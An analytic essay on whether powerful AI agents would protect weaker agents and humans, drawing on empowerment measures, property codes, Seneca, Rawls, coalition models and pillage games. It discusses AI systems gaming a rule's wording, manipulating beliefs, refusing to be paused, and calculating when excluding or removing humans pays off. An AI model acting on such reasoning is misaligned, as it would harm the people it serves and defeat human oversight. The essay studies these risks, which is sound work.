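An older measure, empowerment, accounts for luck by subtracting the uncertainty that remains once the person's own actions are known: H(Sₙ) − H(Sₙ | actions). But Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that calculating another agent's empowerment requires knowledge of its possible actions and a simulator of the world, whereas their own measures require only observation. AI agents with unfamiliar neighbours might only be able to observe them.

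A rule about options covers the heat, unlike a rule about infiltration, because the residents lose every future in which they stay. Whether the agents notice in time depends on how far ahead they look. A measure that covers only the next year would show almost no loss at the start. One that discounts the future by 5 per cent a year would give the town's condition in thirty years about a fifth of the weight of its condition today. The agents could also offset the loss by moving everyone to a large city and giving them money. Most measures of choice would then go up, and the rule would permit an eviction that the whole town opposed.

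*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes AI systems that manage human power instead of pursuing an ordinary reward. By power, Heitzig and Potham mean people's ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which is closer to capability level than to strength in a conflict. They expect such systems to ask for confirmation before making irreversible changes, which would help the town. They also warn that the systems might manipulate people's beliefs, sometimes refuse to be paused, or shift power from some humans to others. They are unsure whether such shifts would be undesirable, since the systems would make them only where doing so raised the total.

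*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) shows where such a shift could enter the calculation. Its method gives each person a score based on their ability to attain each of their possible goals. It then combines these scores across people at each moment, then across later moments, and finally across possible futures. The town's fate depends largely on how the system combines people's scores. Suppose each of the 10,000 residents loses 2 points and a million people elsewhere gain 0.1 points each. A system that added the scores would calculate a net gain of 80,000 points and approve the computing centre. A system that counted only the worst-off person's score would reject it if the residents ended up worst off. Choosing between these formulas means choosing a principle of fairness, and agents with different concepts may not have the same one.

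The number of options a person has also depends on the concepts an agent uses to describe the world. A human might say that someone in a locked cell has one option. An agent that treated every position of every limb as a different state could count millions. To agree that someone has lost options, agents must divide the future into roughly the same states, or at least agree on which goals are worth being able to pursue. They also need an accurate model of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham warn that faulty training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, which would lead an AI to preserve options people could never use.

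### Registers and written codes

Agents could also follow public records without sharing the reasons for them. A land register links coordinates to an owner, and a written code might forbid anyone but the owner from building there. An agent that did not know why humans care about their homes could still look up the coordinates and stay away. Hanson's proposal relies mostly on property rules like these.

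A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* observes that a human body has one obvious boundary, but culture and law decide where a property or a municipality ends, and their rules vary from place to place. He sees an advantage in letting AI systems follow such boundaries, because developers could then build systems to match the ones the law already protects.

In the town's case, the agents could build under the register because nobody owns the land. The heat remains undecided unless the code has an entry about it. Suppose the code bars anyone from raising the average July temperature at the town's weather station by more than half a degree. Any agent with a thermometer can apply that rule, and it would stop the computing centre before the town was in danger. The rule gives a clearer answer than any definition of boundaries or options.

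But agents could obey the code's temperature limit without protecting people from heat. They could cool only the air around the weather station, or keep the temperature within the limit and release steam, which makes heat more dangerous because sweat evaporates more slowly in humid air. People who understood the rule's purpose would see that this was cheating. Agents that followed only its wording might not, or might see it and carry on. Someone would then have to amend the code, and they would need a concept of what it was protecting.

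A register also protects only those who appear in it. Many of the residents may be tenants, whose names are not on any deed, and a code that covered only owners would leave them unprotected. Humans could enter every living person by name and location, which would settle who counts for as long as the agents accepted the list. The agents would have to agree only on how to read an entry, how to match it to a thing in the world, and which version of the record is valid. They could keep agreeing on these while their other concepts changed. But this agreement would not settle cases that the code's drafters failed to foresee, and a population of AIs that keeps inventing new technologies would produce a great many.

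### Consulting those affected

mishka's comments suggest a procedure, under which agents must consult individuals about matters that affect them. Its attraction is that nobody has to define harm in advance. The agents planning the computing centre would not need to know what makes a town unlivable, because they could ask the residents, who do know. The residents would bring up humidity, the tenants and anything else that a code might leave out.

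The agents would still have to know when to ask. Every machine gives off some heat, so if the smallest effect counted, they would have to ask before running any machine. mishka's related rule, that outsiders may object only to serious danger, sets a higher threshold, but "serious" is also a matter of judgement. The residents might consider the loss of their town serious, while the agents might not, because everyone had thirty years to leave.

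Consultation is also a weak protection, because the agents can follow the rule and still build over the objections of all 10,000 residents. A right of veto would protect the town, but it would also let any one resident block the project and any one agent block a hospital. A vote is a compromise between the two, but it needs an agreed way of counting.

The residents also have to understand what they are being asked. The agents might describe the project in concepts that humans lack, or present true facts in an order chosen to win approval. At a minimum, agents and humans need to share the concepts of a question, an answer and a refusal, and enough language to describe the plan. That may be easier than sharing a concept of harm, since people manage it across very different cultures, but a misunderstanding can stay hidden until the building has gone up. Even an honest consultation would leave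 out people not yet born, who would live through the worst of the heat.

Consultation and written codes make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The residents and the agents could agree on limits for temperature and humidity, enter them in the register, and meet again whenever new technology made them out of date. Agents would then need a shared understanding of human needs only at those meetings, and could follow the recorded limits the rest of the time. This still depends on strong agents agreeing to meet again when the residents ask.

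### Individuals that can be copied, merged or briefly run

All four substitutes assume that agents can tell one individual from another. Humans are fairly easy to count because each has one body and nobody can duplicate them, but there are still hard cases. A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* asks when a baby acquires a boundary of its own, and how a dying person's boundary fades. Human societies mostly settle such questions by convention, such as giving a child its own legal identity at birth. Hard cases could be the majority among AI agents.

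If a model runs as a thousand instances at once, Critch's definition would allow a boundary around each instance, since each has its own inputs and outputs. It would also allow one around the whole group if the instances shared a memory. Critch mentions a third possibility based on functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a calculation that may be running in many places. Under this theory, an agent would treat anything that runs its calculation as itself. The boundary then lies in an abstract space of programs, and two agents running nearly identical programs have to decide whether they are one individual or two.

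Copying most weakens rights that give each individual a share of something. If the town's 10,000 residents and one AI agent vote on the computing centre, the residents can outvote the agent. If the agent first makes a million copies of itself, the residents have just under 1 per cent of the votes. A measure that adds up everyone's options has the same weakness. A simple prohibition on attack is less vulnerable to copying, because adding a million protected agents does not make it any more permissible to attack a human. But copying can also create conflicts between protections. The copies would need power and cooling, and the agent can argue that closing the computing centre would kill them.

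One remedy is to give each original model a single share, which it must divide among all its copies and successors. An agent would then gain no votes by copying itself. The share should cover votes and resources but not protection from attack, because dividing that protection among a million copies would leave each with almost none. The remedy also depends on tracing descent, which an agent could hide by changing its copies slightly, mixing in parts of other models and presenting the results as newcomers. Someone could also train many similar models from scratch, so the rule works only if new models are expensive to make or someone controls who may register them. Humans can also increase their numbers, but each child takes about two decades to become a voter.

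Merging raises the opposite problem. If two agents merge and keep one share, they lose half their votes, but if they keep both, the rule has to count one mind as two individuals. They must also decide how to combine their goals. In his reply to Wei Dai in *acausal normalcy*, Critch warns that an agent might exaggerate its preferences before a merger to get more of what it wants. If the merged agent adds up the scores the two agents give each outcome, multiplying one agent's scores by a thousand has the same effect as counting a thousand copies of it. Multiplying the two agents' scores together, as in John Nash's standard solution to bargaining problems, removes the gain from this kind of exaggeration, because the factor of a thousand then applies equally to every outcome. It does not remove the gain from copying, since a thousand copies would enter the product a thousand times.

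Instances that run only briefly are also hard to classify. An AI model may run for ten seconds to answer a question and then stop. Critch's definition would probably exclude such an instance, because it makes no decisions that keep it going. The rule about sentient beings in *Exploring non-anthropocentric aspects of AI existential safety* would cover it if it had any experience during those ten seconds. If stopping such an instance counted as killing, nobody could use these systems. If only long-running agents had rights, a strong agent could remove a rival's protection by repeatedly interrupting it.

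Humans would pass any reasonable test of persistence. The greater danger to them is that agents who can be copied might write rules to suit their own condition. Such agents might treat destroying one running copy as minor damage that the offender repairs by restoring a backup, but humans have no backup. A rule against destroying anyone's last copy would suit both agents and humans, because there is only one copy of each human. It would forbid killing the town's residents, but not injuring them, locking them up or making the town so hot that they had to leave.

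## Why a strong agent might want the weak protected

In comments on LessWrong, mishka argues that a strong agent should want rules that protect weak ones, because it may not stay strong. Without that risk, it would have no obvious reason to want them, since it can already defend itself and the rules would stop it from taking things it could otherwise take.

### The argument from future rank

Like an ordinary human, a superintelligence cannot fully predict the future, so it does not know where it will eventually rank in ability or power. If the rules protect only the strongest agents, any agent that drops out of that group loses its protection, so no agent is safe in the long run. An agent that wants lasting safety therefore has a reason to support general rules that protect agents at every level, and to help keep them in force. Mishka thinks this might be enough to counterbalance unrestricted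 competition.

Greater intelligence may not help an agent much in predicting its rank, because its rank depends on rivals who are also becoming more intelligent and on agents that nobody has built yet. If newcomers overtake it, an agent can fall in rank without losing any of its abilities. But imperfect prediction alone is not enough to make a strong agent want the weak protected. An agent that gives itself a 99.9 per cent chance of staying strong is still uncertain about its future, yet it may decide that the burdens of the rules outweigh their benefits.

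A private treaty with a few powerful allies, which a strong agent might also prefer, would protect it only while those allies stayed powerful. A general rule would also bind agents that rose later. Mishka expects newcomers to be naturally inclined to join such an arrangement, and they would have the same reason to join as everyone else. The arrangement would still need enforcement, because an agent could want the rule and still break it.

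### Older versions of the rule

The Roman philosopher Seneca, in *On Master and Slave*, made a similar argument to slave owners in the first century AD. He advised, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters", partly because anyone's rank can change. He mentions men of distinguished birth who began military careers and ended up as a shepherd or the caretaker of a cottage. To an owner who objects that he has no master, Seneca answers that he is still young, and lists people who entered captivity late in life, including King Croesus and Plato. He also tells of Callistus, whose master sold him in a batch of worthless slaves. Callistus later rose so high that his former master stood in line at his door, and Callistus turned him away.

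Writers on AI call a nearly identical sentence the "meta-golden rule" and credit it to the statistician I. J. Good, an early theorist of machine superintelligence. The attribution is uncertain, because an author who helped to popularise the rule in the early 1990s could not find where Good had published it and only remembered hearing about it in the 1960s. Good's *The Chief Entities* (1980) discusses relations between humans and far more advanced beings but does not state the rule. He expects fear of retaliation to matter more than ethics in galactic politics, at least until "cosmic maturity".

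The rule has a gap as advice to an individual, because an owner who treats his slaves well does not thereby get a kind master if he later becomes a slave. His new master may know nothing about how he behaved. Callistus's owner would have gained from kindness only because the man he sold was the one who rose. Romans knew that people could fall into slavery, yet Seneca describes them as haughty, cruel and insulting towards their slaves. Mishka's version would close the gap with rules that the whole society maintains, so that a fallen agent does not have to rely on its new superiors remembering its kindness.

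Slate Star Codex's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017) gives a different reason for the strong to protect the weak. Its superintelligences commit in advance to treating later ones as equals, each expecting every other reasonable superintelligence to do the same. This resembles acausal trade, which is coordination without contact. One superintelligence that does not exist yet also asks an older one to spare the biological civilisation that will create it, and threatens any superintelligence that refuses to commit. On this reasoning the civilisation matters only because it will produce an AI, so its protection could end once the AI exists. Mishka's argument assumes only that self-interested agents want to go on existing, and does not rely on acausal trade or on bargains with agents that do not exist yet.

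### A worked illustration

A small model with invented numbers shows how much uncertainty the argument needs. An agent is strong now and will stay strong with probability p. Under the rule, it pays a cost c for respecting the weak while it is strong, and gains a benefit b from protection if it falls. It favours the rule when:

(1 − p)b > pc

Suppose an agent has probability p of staying strong. Let b, the benefit of being protected if it becomes weak, be 10, and let c, the loss from respecting the weak while it is strong, be 1. At p = 0.90, the expected benefit is 1.0 and the expected loss is 0.90, so the agent favours the rule. At p = 0.95, the expected benefit is 0.5 and the expected loss is 0.95, so the agent rejects it. The tipping point is p = b/(b + c), or about 0.91 here. An agent that is 99 per cent sure of staying strong would favour the rule only if b were more than 99 times c.

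That may be possible, because b can be very large. An agent that becomes weak without protection may cease to exist, and mishka considers agents that might hope for immortality. If b were 1,000 and c were still 1, the agent would favour the rule at any p up to about 0.999.

An agent is also less likely to stay strong the longer the period. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of falling each year and never recovers from a fall. Its chance of still being strong is about 0.95 after five years, 0.90 after ten and 0.37 after a century. With b = 10 and c = 1, an agent that cares only about its position in five years rejects the rule, while one that cares only about its position in ten years narrowly favours it. If the agent instead loses c in every year it is strong and gains b in every year it is weak, it has to look about 19 years ahead before it favours the rule, because it is probably still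 strong and losing c in the early years.

Patience therefore matters as much as lifespan. An agent that gave each year 5 per cent less weight than the one before would favour the rule if it expected to live forever, but at 20 per cent it would reject the rule however long it expected to live.

An agent that can secure its rank has less reason to favour the rule protecting the weak. If it cuts its yearly chance of falling from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, its chance of still being strong in ten years rises to 99 per cent. It would then favour the rule only if it cared about its position roughly 95 years from now, instead of ten. Seneca describes kings whose rank protected them completely from injury, yet who insisted that others had injured them so that they could do harm in return.

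Fear of falling can also push an agent towards domination. At p = 0.90, an agent without the rule has an expected loss of 1.0 from a fall. The rule replaces that with an expected loss of 0.90. If the agent could instead raise p to 0.99, its expected loss from a fall would drop to 0.1, so it would prefer this to the rule if it gave up less than 0.80 to do it. It might raise p by building better defences, or by disarming or destroying its rivals.

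Even an agent that dominated Earth might not be the strongest in the universe. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) suggests that powerful beings elsewhere may have agreed on norms, and that people may have prudential as well as moral reasons to build a superintelligence that follows them. Good also thought that older civilisations must have formed a stable and peaceful organisation. He took humanity's survival as strong evidence for this, but humanity would also have survived if there were no such civilisations.

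The possibility of stronger beings gives a dominant AI some reason to spare humans, but only if it expects those beings to treat it as it treated the weak. Their norms might also require very little. Good imagined humans living in a "galactic zoo", observed by beings who had not announced themselves, and thought this better than living in a jungle.

### The veil of ignorance

Philosophers and economists have also used uncertainty about rank to decide which rules are fair. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi asked what kind of society people would choose if they had an equal chance of ending up as any of its members. The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They wouldn't know their class, talents or place in it and, unlike the people in Harsanyi's version, they wouldn't know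 the odds of ending up in any position.

The two approaches can give different answers in the model above. In a society of 100 agents, 10 of them weak, the rule gives the weak a total benefit of 100 and the strong a total loss of 90. Harsanyi's chooser, who wants the highest average, would accept it. If only five agents are weak, the benefit is 50 and the loss is 95, so the chooser would reject the rule and leave those five without protection. Rawls thought people behind the veil would give priority to the worst position. The rule improves that position in both societies, so they would accept it in both.

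Harsanyi and Rawls ask people to imagine that they do not know their rank. Someone who knows they are rich can ask why a choice they never made should bind them. Mishka's agents really do not know their future rank, so they do not need a prior commitment to fairness to want the weak protected. The argument therefore suits AI systems that may have no such commitment better.

But these agents know their present rank. Behind Harsanyi's veil everyone faces the same odds, so people with the same attitude to risk make the same choice. Here, the strongest agent might see a 1 per cent chance that it will ever need protection, while a middling agent sees a 40 per cent chance. With b = 10 and c = 1, the middling agent would favour the rule and the strongest would reject it, although the strongest most needs restraining. Rawls expected people to keep to the principles they had chosen even after they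 learned who they were, but a self-interested agent may stop supporting the rule once it is sure that it will not fall in rank.

The veil comparison also depends on who takes part in the choice. Rawls limited his principles of justice to beings capable of a sense of justice, which excludes animals, although he thought cruelty to them was wrong. Mishka's argument has a similar limit, which may exclude humans.

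### How far down the protection reaches

Self-interest gives a strong agent a reason to want weaker agents protected only if it could become as weak as they are, and even at its weakest it may be far more capable than humans. A superintelligence that lost most of its influence might still think thousands of times faster than a person. It could want protection for superintelligences in that position without wanting any for humans.

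Seneca drew a line of this kind between slaves and animals. Free Romans could become slaves but not animals. He approved of a friend who lashed his slaves only with words, and added that "only dumb animals need the thong".

Splitting the weak in the earlier example into middling AIs, weak AIs and humans shows how an agent could favour the full rule and still want to leave humans out. The agent again has a 90 per cent chance of staying strong. It has an 8 per cent chance of becoming a middling AI, a 2 per cent chance of becoming a weak one, and no chance of falling to the level of a human. Protection is worth 10 at any level. The agent gives up value by respecting the weak only if it stays strong: 0.7 for middling AIs, 0.2 for weak AIs and 0.1 for humans, or 1 in total.

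| Protected group | Chance of falling to this level | Expected benefit | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling AIs | 8% | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Weak AIs | 2% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Humans | 0% | 0 | 0.09 |
| All three | 10% | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The agent prefers protecting all three groups to having no rule. But if the rule left out humans, the agent would keep the whole benefit and reduce what it gives up to 0.81.

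Even a highly capable agent can lose almost all its power. If a rival seized an AI's computers and kept the AI only as a stored file, the AI would have less power than almost any human. Agents that feared this would want protection for the completely powerless, but they could write that protection to cover only software.

*Exploring non-anthropocentric aspects of AI existential safety* warns that the criteria for who is protected can change. A strong agent that excludes humans today might set a precedent that others later use against it.

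Roman slavery offers some support for this reply. Seneca complains that owners treated slaves as if they were beasts of burden. Because Romans already accepted whipping some living things, an owner could treat a person the same way. But Seneca responded by insisting that slaves were men, without objecting to how animals were treated. AI agents might also prefer to defend the line they had drawn between protected and unprotected agents rather than protect everyone below it.

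The reply works when the extra risk to the agents outweighs what they gain by excluding humans. In the example above, the agent gains 0.09 by excluding humans. It has a 10 per cent chance of falling, and it loses 10 if it falls without protection. It would therefore have a selfish reason to include humans only if excluding them raised the chance that a fallen agent loses its protection by more than nine percentage points. If the agent gained a tenth as much by excluding humans, an increase of just over 0.9 percentage points would be enough.

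The criterion for who gets protected also matters. A minimum level of ability is dangerous for the agents themselves, because in a population that keeps improving, one generation's leading systems could fall below a later generation's minimum. But an agent that expects always to run on a computer has little reason to worry about a rule that protects only software, unless excluding humans makes the population more willing to exclude other groups. The reply is therefore weakest against the software-only rule, which is also the rule that would harm humans most.

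Agents have to set some limit on whom they protect. Protecting all sentient beings might require them to protect insects, and each group they add increases the burden. Whether strong agents could stop protecting the weak and still trust one another also depends on how power is distributed among them.

Humans can also make their case to AI systems directly. *Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025) is an open letter asking future advanced AIs to be "nice" to life on Earth. It is partly meant to prompt discussion of which impartial arguments for niceness exist and whether AIs with radically different ontologies could follow them. Such AIs may find Mishka's argument easier to follow than an appeal to human ethics, since it starts from an interest they would already have. But an AI that understood the argument could also work out whether its rank was secure enough for it to ignore the argument.

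### Agents with no use for insurance

In this argument, the rule is a kind of insurance, which is worth little to an agent that does not value its own survival. An AI built to finish a single task might not mind being switched off afterwards. If such an agent gained only 0.5 from protection and still lost 1 by respecting the weak, it would reject the rule whenever its chance of staying strong was above a third.

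One answer is that almost any long-term goal gives an agent a reason to survive, because it cannot work towards the goal once it is gone. This answer fails if another agent will carry on the work. An AI whose successor shares its goals may lose nothing by being replaced, and might welcome a more capable successor. Such agents might want rules that protect their projects and the resources and records those projects need, but they could treat individuals as replaceable. Humans would gain little from such rules, since most people want to go on living even if someone else could finish their work.

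An agent that does value its survival may have a better option than the rule. If it expects to fall behind, it could merge with a stronger agent in return for some influence over their joint goals. Suppose a merger would save 8 of the 10 units it would otherwise lose by falling behind. Protection would then save only 2 more, and at p = 0.90 the agent would reject the rule because the expected benefit of 0.2 is well below the 0.90 it would give up.

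An agent that has already lost its power may have little to offer in a merger, so merging would not always be possible. An agent would do better to merge while it was still strong. The population would then lose an agent that might have supported the rule protecting the weak, and the merged agent could be more secure than either original.

An agent could also spend its resources on upgrading itself. If all the agents upgrade at the same pace, their ranks stay the same, so none becomes more secure and they all still have a reason to want the rule. An agent that controls far more computing power than its rivals might stay ahead indefinitely, and would need insurance much less. Most humans could neither merge with an AI nor upgrade fast enough to keep up with one, so they would still need the rule after the agents best able to maintain it had lost interest.

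## Which spreads of power keep the weak inside the arrangement

An agent that is sure to stay strong doesn't need insurance against becoming weak, but it might still leave others alone if attacking them would endanger it. Whether it does depends on how much power each agent has and who could combine against whom. Economists have worked this out for politics with no courts or constitutions to enforce promises, using models that don't require the agents to be human.

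### Why rivals may leave one another alone

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin study a group in which any strong enough coalition can remove everyone else. Each agent has a fixed amount of power, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' power. In the basic version, a coalition can remove the others if it holds more than half of the group's power. The losers get nothing and never come back. The survivors divide everything in proportion to their power, but some of them can then form a new coalition and remove the rest.

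No agent joins a coalition that would remove it next, so agents have to work out which coalitions would last. A coalition lasts, or is self-enforcing, if it contains no smaller self-enforcing coalition with more than half of its power. This definition is recursive and starts from a single agent, which is self-enforcing because nobody is left to remove it. Two agents of unequal power are not self-enforcing, because the stronger has more than half of the power and can remove the weaker. Three agents of unequal power are self-enforcing as long as none has more power than the other two combined.

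If several self-enforcing coalitions are strong enough to take over, the one with the least total power forms, because each of its members gets a larger share in it than in any of the others, and together they have the power to insist on it. Unless two coalitions have exactly equal power, the rules give a single outcome for any group.

If three agents have powers of 3, 4 and 5, the total is 12, so a coalition needs more than 6 to remove another agent. No agent has that much alone, but any two do. If agents 4 and 5 removed agent 3, however, agent 5 would hold 5 of the remaining 9 units and could remove agent 4. Agent 4 foresees this and refuses to join. Agent 3 refuses to join either of the others for the same reason. All three survive, even if each would be willing to destroy the other two.

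If the strongest agent has a power of 8 instead of 5, it holds more than half of the total of 15, so it removes both of the others without needing a partner.

### A weak fourth agent

If an agent with a power of 0.5 joins the stable group of 3, 4 and 5, the three strong agents can safely remove it, because they have 12 of the 12.5 units and already know that they will leave one another alone afterwards. The newcomer can't save itself by siding with two of them against the third. If it sided with agents 4 and 5, for example, agent 5 would outweigh its two partners, who have 4.5 between them, so agent 4 would refuse. The weaker agent in every other pair would refuse for the same reason.

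Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that adding any one agent to a self-enforcing group makes it no longer self-enforcing. Either the old members or the newcomer must have more than half the power, and that side can carry on without the other. Strong AI agents could therefore keep a lasting peace among themselves while giving humans nothing.

The model probably exaggerates the danger to an agent that owns very little, because it assumes that removing an agent causes no losses. Removing the weak agent raises the other three's joint share from 96 to 100 per cent, so an attack that destroyed more than 4 per cent of everything would leave them worse off. But the model also assumes that agents own things in proportion to their power. Humans own nearly all the land, machines and energy supplies on Earth. If they kept these while losing the power to defend them, others could gain much more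 by removing humans than humans' share of power suggests.

### When a weak agent is worth keeping

Raising the weakest agent's power from 0.5 to 1.5 changes the result. It can now form a self-enforcing coalition with agents 3 and 4, because agent 4 no longer has more power than its two partners combined. Together they hold 8.5 of the 13.5 units, and they remove agent 5, the strongest. Agents 3 and 4 could have removed the weakest agent instead, but they get larger shares by removing the strongest. Afterwards, agent 3 has a selfish reason to defend the weakest agent, because without it agent 4 could remove agent 3.

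The weak agent survives here because its power is greater than the gap of 1 between two of the strong agents, so it can stop the stronger of its two partners from dominating. When the strong agents are more closely matched, an even weaker agent can do this. With powers of 0.5, 3, 4 and 4.4, the agents with 0.5, 4 and 4.4 form the surviving coalition. They remove the agent with 3, although it is six times as powerful as their weakest member.

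Weak agents can also survive by combining their power. An agent with power 0.6 or 0.7 would not survive as the only weak agent beside agents 3, 4 and 5. If both are present, their combined power is 1.3, and the model predicts that they survive along with agents 3 and 4.

On this model, humans could be safe while weaker than every leading AI system, but together they would need enough power to tip the balance between two of them. They might fall far short of that. If the leading systems had powers of 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 and all of humanity had 1, humans would make no difference. They would matter only if two of the systems were almost exactly equal, and only until one of those two improved.

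### Making attacks harder

It seems natural that the weak would be safer if defence were easier than attack. The model can represent easier defence by requiring a coalition to hold more than, say, 60 per cent of the power before it can remove the others.

This saves the weaker agents in the group of 3, 4 and 8. Agent 8 has 53 per cent of the power, which is no longer enough to act alone. It could remove one of the others with the help of the remaining one, but it would then have about two thirds of the power or more and could remove its helper. Both therefore refuse to help, and all three survive.

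The same change endangers the weakest agent in the group of 3, 4 and 5. Agents 4 and 5 together hold 75 per cent of the power, enough to remove agent 3. Agent 5 would then hold only 56 per cent of what remains, too little to remove agent 4. Agent 4 no longer risks being removed by agent 5, so the two of them remove agent 3.

Good defences protect agents from their allies as well as their enemies, so they can remove the fear of an ally that had been agent 3's only protection. An agent is safe regardless of what the others plan only if its defences would hold against all of them at once. The agent with power 0.5, alongside agents with 3, 4 and 5, would be safe in this way only if attackers needed more than 24 times their victim's power.

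### When power shifts

Three agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5 may not stay at those levels. If the strongest agent's power grows by 10 per cent a year and the others' by 5 per cent, in the eighth year it becomes more powerful than the other two combined and can remove them both.

Agents 3 and 4 can see this coming, and they have enough power to remove their rival now. But that would leave agent 3 alone with agent 4, which could remove it at once. Agent 3 does better to wait, because waiting gives it seven safe years. The distrust that had kept the peace therefore also prevents the weaker agents from containing the rival that will end it.

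This kind of growth gives agents 3 and 4 some reason to keep the agent with a power of 0.5. If that agent also grows by 5 per cent a year, it delays the strongest agent's takeover by about a year and a half. An ally with 1.5 would be much more useful, because agents 3 and 4 could then remove their rival without turning on each other. So a weak agent may be more valuable when the balance of power is changing than when it is fixed, at least to the agents that are falling behind.

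Agents can also shift power through their own decisions, such as admitting a new member or giving someone a vote. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, study groups whose present choices determine who decides later. In one of their examples, an elite rules through an absolute monarchy, though both the elite and the middle class would prefer a constitutional monarchy. But a constitutional monarchy would give the middle class enough power to bring in full democracy, which the elite likes least. If the elite cares enough about the future, it therefore keeps the absolute monarchy.

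Strong AI agents might refuse humans a secure legal position for the same reason, even if everyone would gain from it at first. They would do so only if they believed humans could use the position to demand more.

The 2012 paper also shows how looking ahead can protect the weak. An arrangement lasts if the alternatives that a powerful enough group would prefer are unstable, so the weak are safe when removing them would start a series of changes that the removers would regret. For example, in a group of agents with power 1.5, 3 and 4, removing the weakest leads the agent with 4 to remove the agent with 3. Removing an agent with 0.5 from a group whose other members have 3, 4 and 5 starts no such series.

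### Property without law

In these models, agents do not become more powerful by taking things, but in reality plunder can pay for more soldiers or, for an AI agent, more computers. *Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) allows for this with "pillage games", in which agents divide a fixed amount of wealth and a coalition's power can depend on how much its members own. Any coalition can take from a less powerful one without spending wealth or risking failure.

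Jordan looks for a "stable set" of ways to divide the wealth, a concept from the founders of game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A set is stable if no coalition is both able and willing to move from one division in it to another, and if, from any division outside it, some coalition is both able and willing to move to one inside. Jordan shows that these are also the divisions that agents would leave alone if they foresaw the later rounds of pillage. Agents can therefore respect property without any law, because each potential thief expects that the pillage that followed would leave it worse off.

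He also proves that every stable set is finite. Since there are infinitely many ways to divide wealth, almost all of them are open to pillage.

*Majority rule with dollar voting* (Jordan, 2003) identifies the lasting divisions of wealth, called the stable set, in a related game where wealth is the only source of power and any coalition with more than half of it can take everything. A division is in the stable set if one agent owns everything, if one agent has exactly half, or if the wealth is shared equally and the number of agents sharing it is a power of two, such as two, four or eight.

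These strange numbers again come from the agents' fear of what comes next. If three agents have a third each, two of them can rob the other and take half each, and that division lasts. If four agents have a quarter each, three of them could rob the fourth, but no lasting division would give all three more than a quarter. If one of them took half, the other two would have to share the remaining half, so at least one would have no more than before. If two of them took half each, the third would have nothing. At least one of the three would therefore refuse to join in, so the four leave one another alone.

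Small owners can be safe in this game beside a very rich one. Suppose an AI owns exactly half of everything and a thousand humans share the other half. The humans cannot rob the AI because they do not have more than half. The AI needs partners to rob anyone, and it would join them only if it gained. But any gain would put it above half, and it could then take everything from its partners too, so no human who understood this would help it.

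A small change in the AI's share upsets the balance. With slightly more than half, the AI could take everything at once. With 49 per cent, it could join a few humans who had just over 1 per cent between them, rob everyone else, and settle at exactly half while its partners shared the other half. The game also doesn't protect agents that start with nothing, since two AIs with half each are stable whether or not anyone else exists.

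Both of Jordan's games assume that pillage always succeeds and destroys nothing. Real attacks can fail and often ruin what the attacker wanted, so it's likely that many more divisions of wealth would last than do in the games. The risk of losses would most protect owners who could inflict heavy losses on an attacker, which the weakest usually can't.

A later paper by Jordan, *Power and efficiency in production pillage games*, considers changes that would increase production but also shift power. Dividing up large estates might raise the harvest enough to make everyone richer, including the old landowners if the new ones compensated them. But the old landowners might lose the power to enforce that compensation, so they would block the change. Humans would be in a similar position if AI agents could run factories and power stations better than humans could. Handing these over to the agents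 might make everyone richer, but humans would need some way to secure their share afterwards.

### The claim that AIs would leave humans out

Yudkowsky expected superintelligences to cooperate without humans because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. The coalition model gives a similar result without this assumption. The agent with 0.5 understands the situation perfectly but still loses because no other agent needs it. Teaching humans to read an AI's code would remove Yudkowsky's obstacle but would not give them anything to bargain with. Humans with enough power to change which side wins might still lose their place if no AI could tell whether they would keep a promise.

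*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), develops the objection at more length. It responds to the hope that AIs would need property rights among themselves and that these rights would protect humans too. It argues that even if many AIs did set up a system of law, they would have no reason to include humans in it. Two AIs can agree to leave each other's things alone without also agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to a much weaker species.

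It compares AIs with humans, who did not respect the property of dodos and whose few laws protecting animals reflect human values and tastes. Until fairly recently, humans did not even respect the property of people from other cultures. A man who takes eggs from a hen in his own barn does not get a reputation as a thief, so an AI that took things from humans would not need to worry that other AIs would stop trusting it.

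The comparison with other cultures is the most troubling of these. Unlike dodos, many of the people whom colonial powers dispossessed could sign treaties, and did. They could also trade, explain what they wanted and recognise a broken promise. None of this protected them when the other side was much stronger. The example therefore counts against the hope that humans would be safe because they, unlike animals, can understand and follow rules.

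The line between insiders and outsiders can move. Many states, for example, now recognise property claims that their predecessors ignored. But the people on both sides were human, so they could have children together, learn each other's languages and recognise the same injuries. A similar change among AI agents would have to happen without most of these advantages, and in time to help humans.

The comparison with hens is a reply to the argument that agents who exclude humans set a dangerous precedent for themselves. The reply works if every AI sees the line between humans and AIs as clearly as people see the line between farmers and hens. That is less certain if the population includes old models, damaged copies, human minds running on computers and systems that are part human. An AI that took from one of these might worry the others, but taking from ordinary humans would worry them less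 because ordinary humans are far from any doubtful case.

If Anyone Builds It also asks readers to imagine a city founded on the principle that mice make all the important decisions and own most of the property. The mice choose policies by running across a board with options written on it, and the human residents are legally required to obey. It is safe to predict that the humans would end up with nearly all the power, though nobody can say when the arrangement would collapse or what would replace it. The prediction depends only on the mismatch between the mice's legal authority and the humans' actual power.

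People sometimes keep property they could never defend themselves. A baby who inherits a fortune usually still has it years later, and so does a patient in a coma, because other adults enforce the law on their behalf. The obvious reply is that those adults were once babies and may one day be patients, so they have a kind of interest in protecting the weak that an AI with no prospect of becoming human lacks. But the example still shows that the mouse city fails because none of its strong residents has a reason to defend the mice, not merely because mice are weak.

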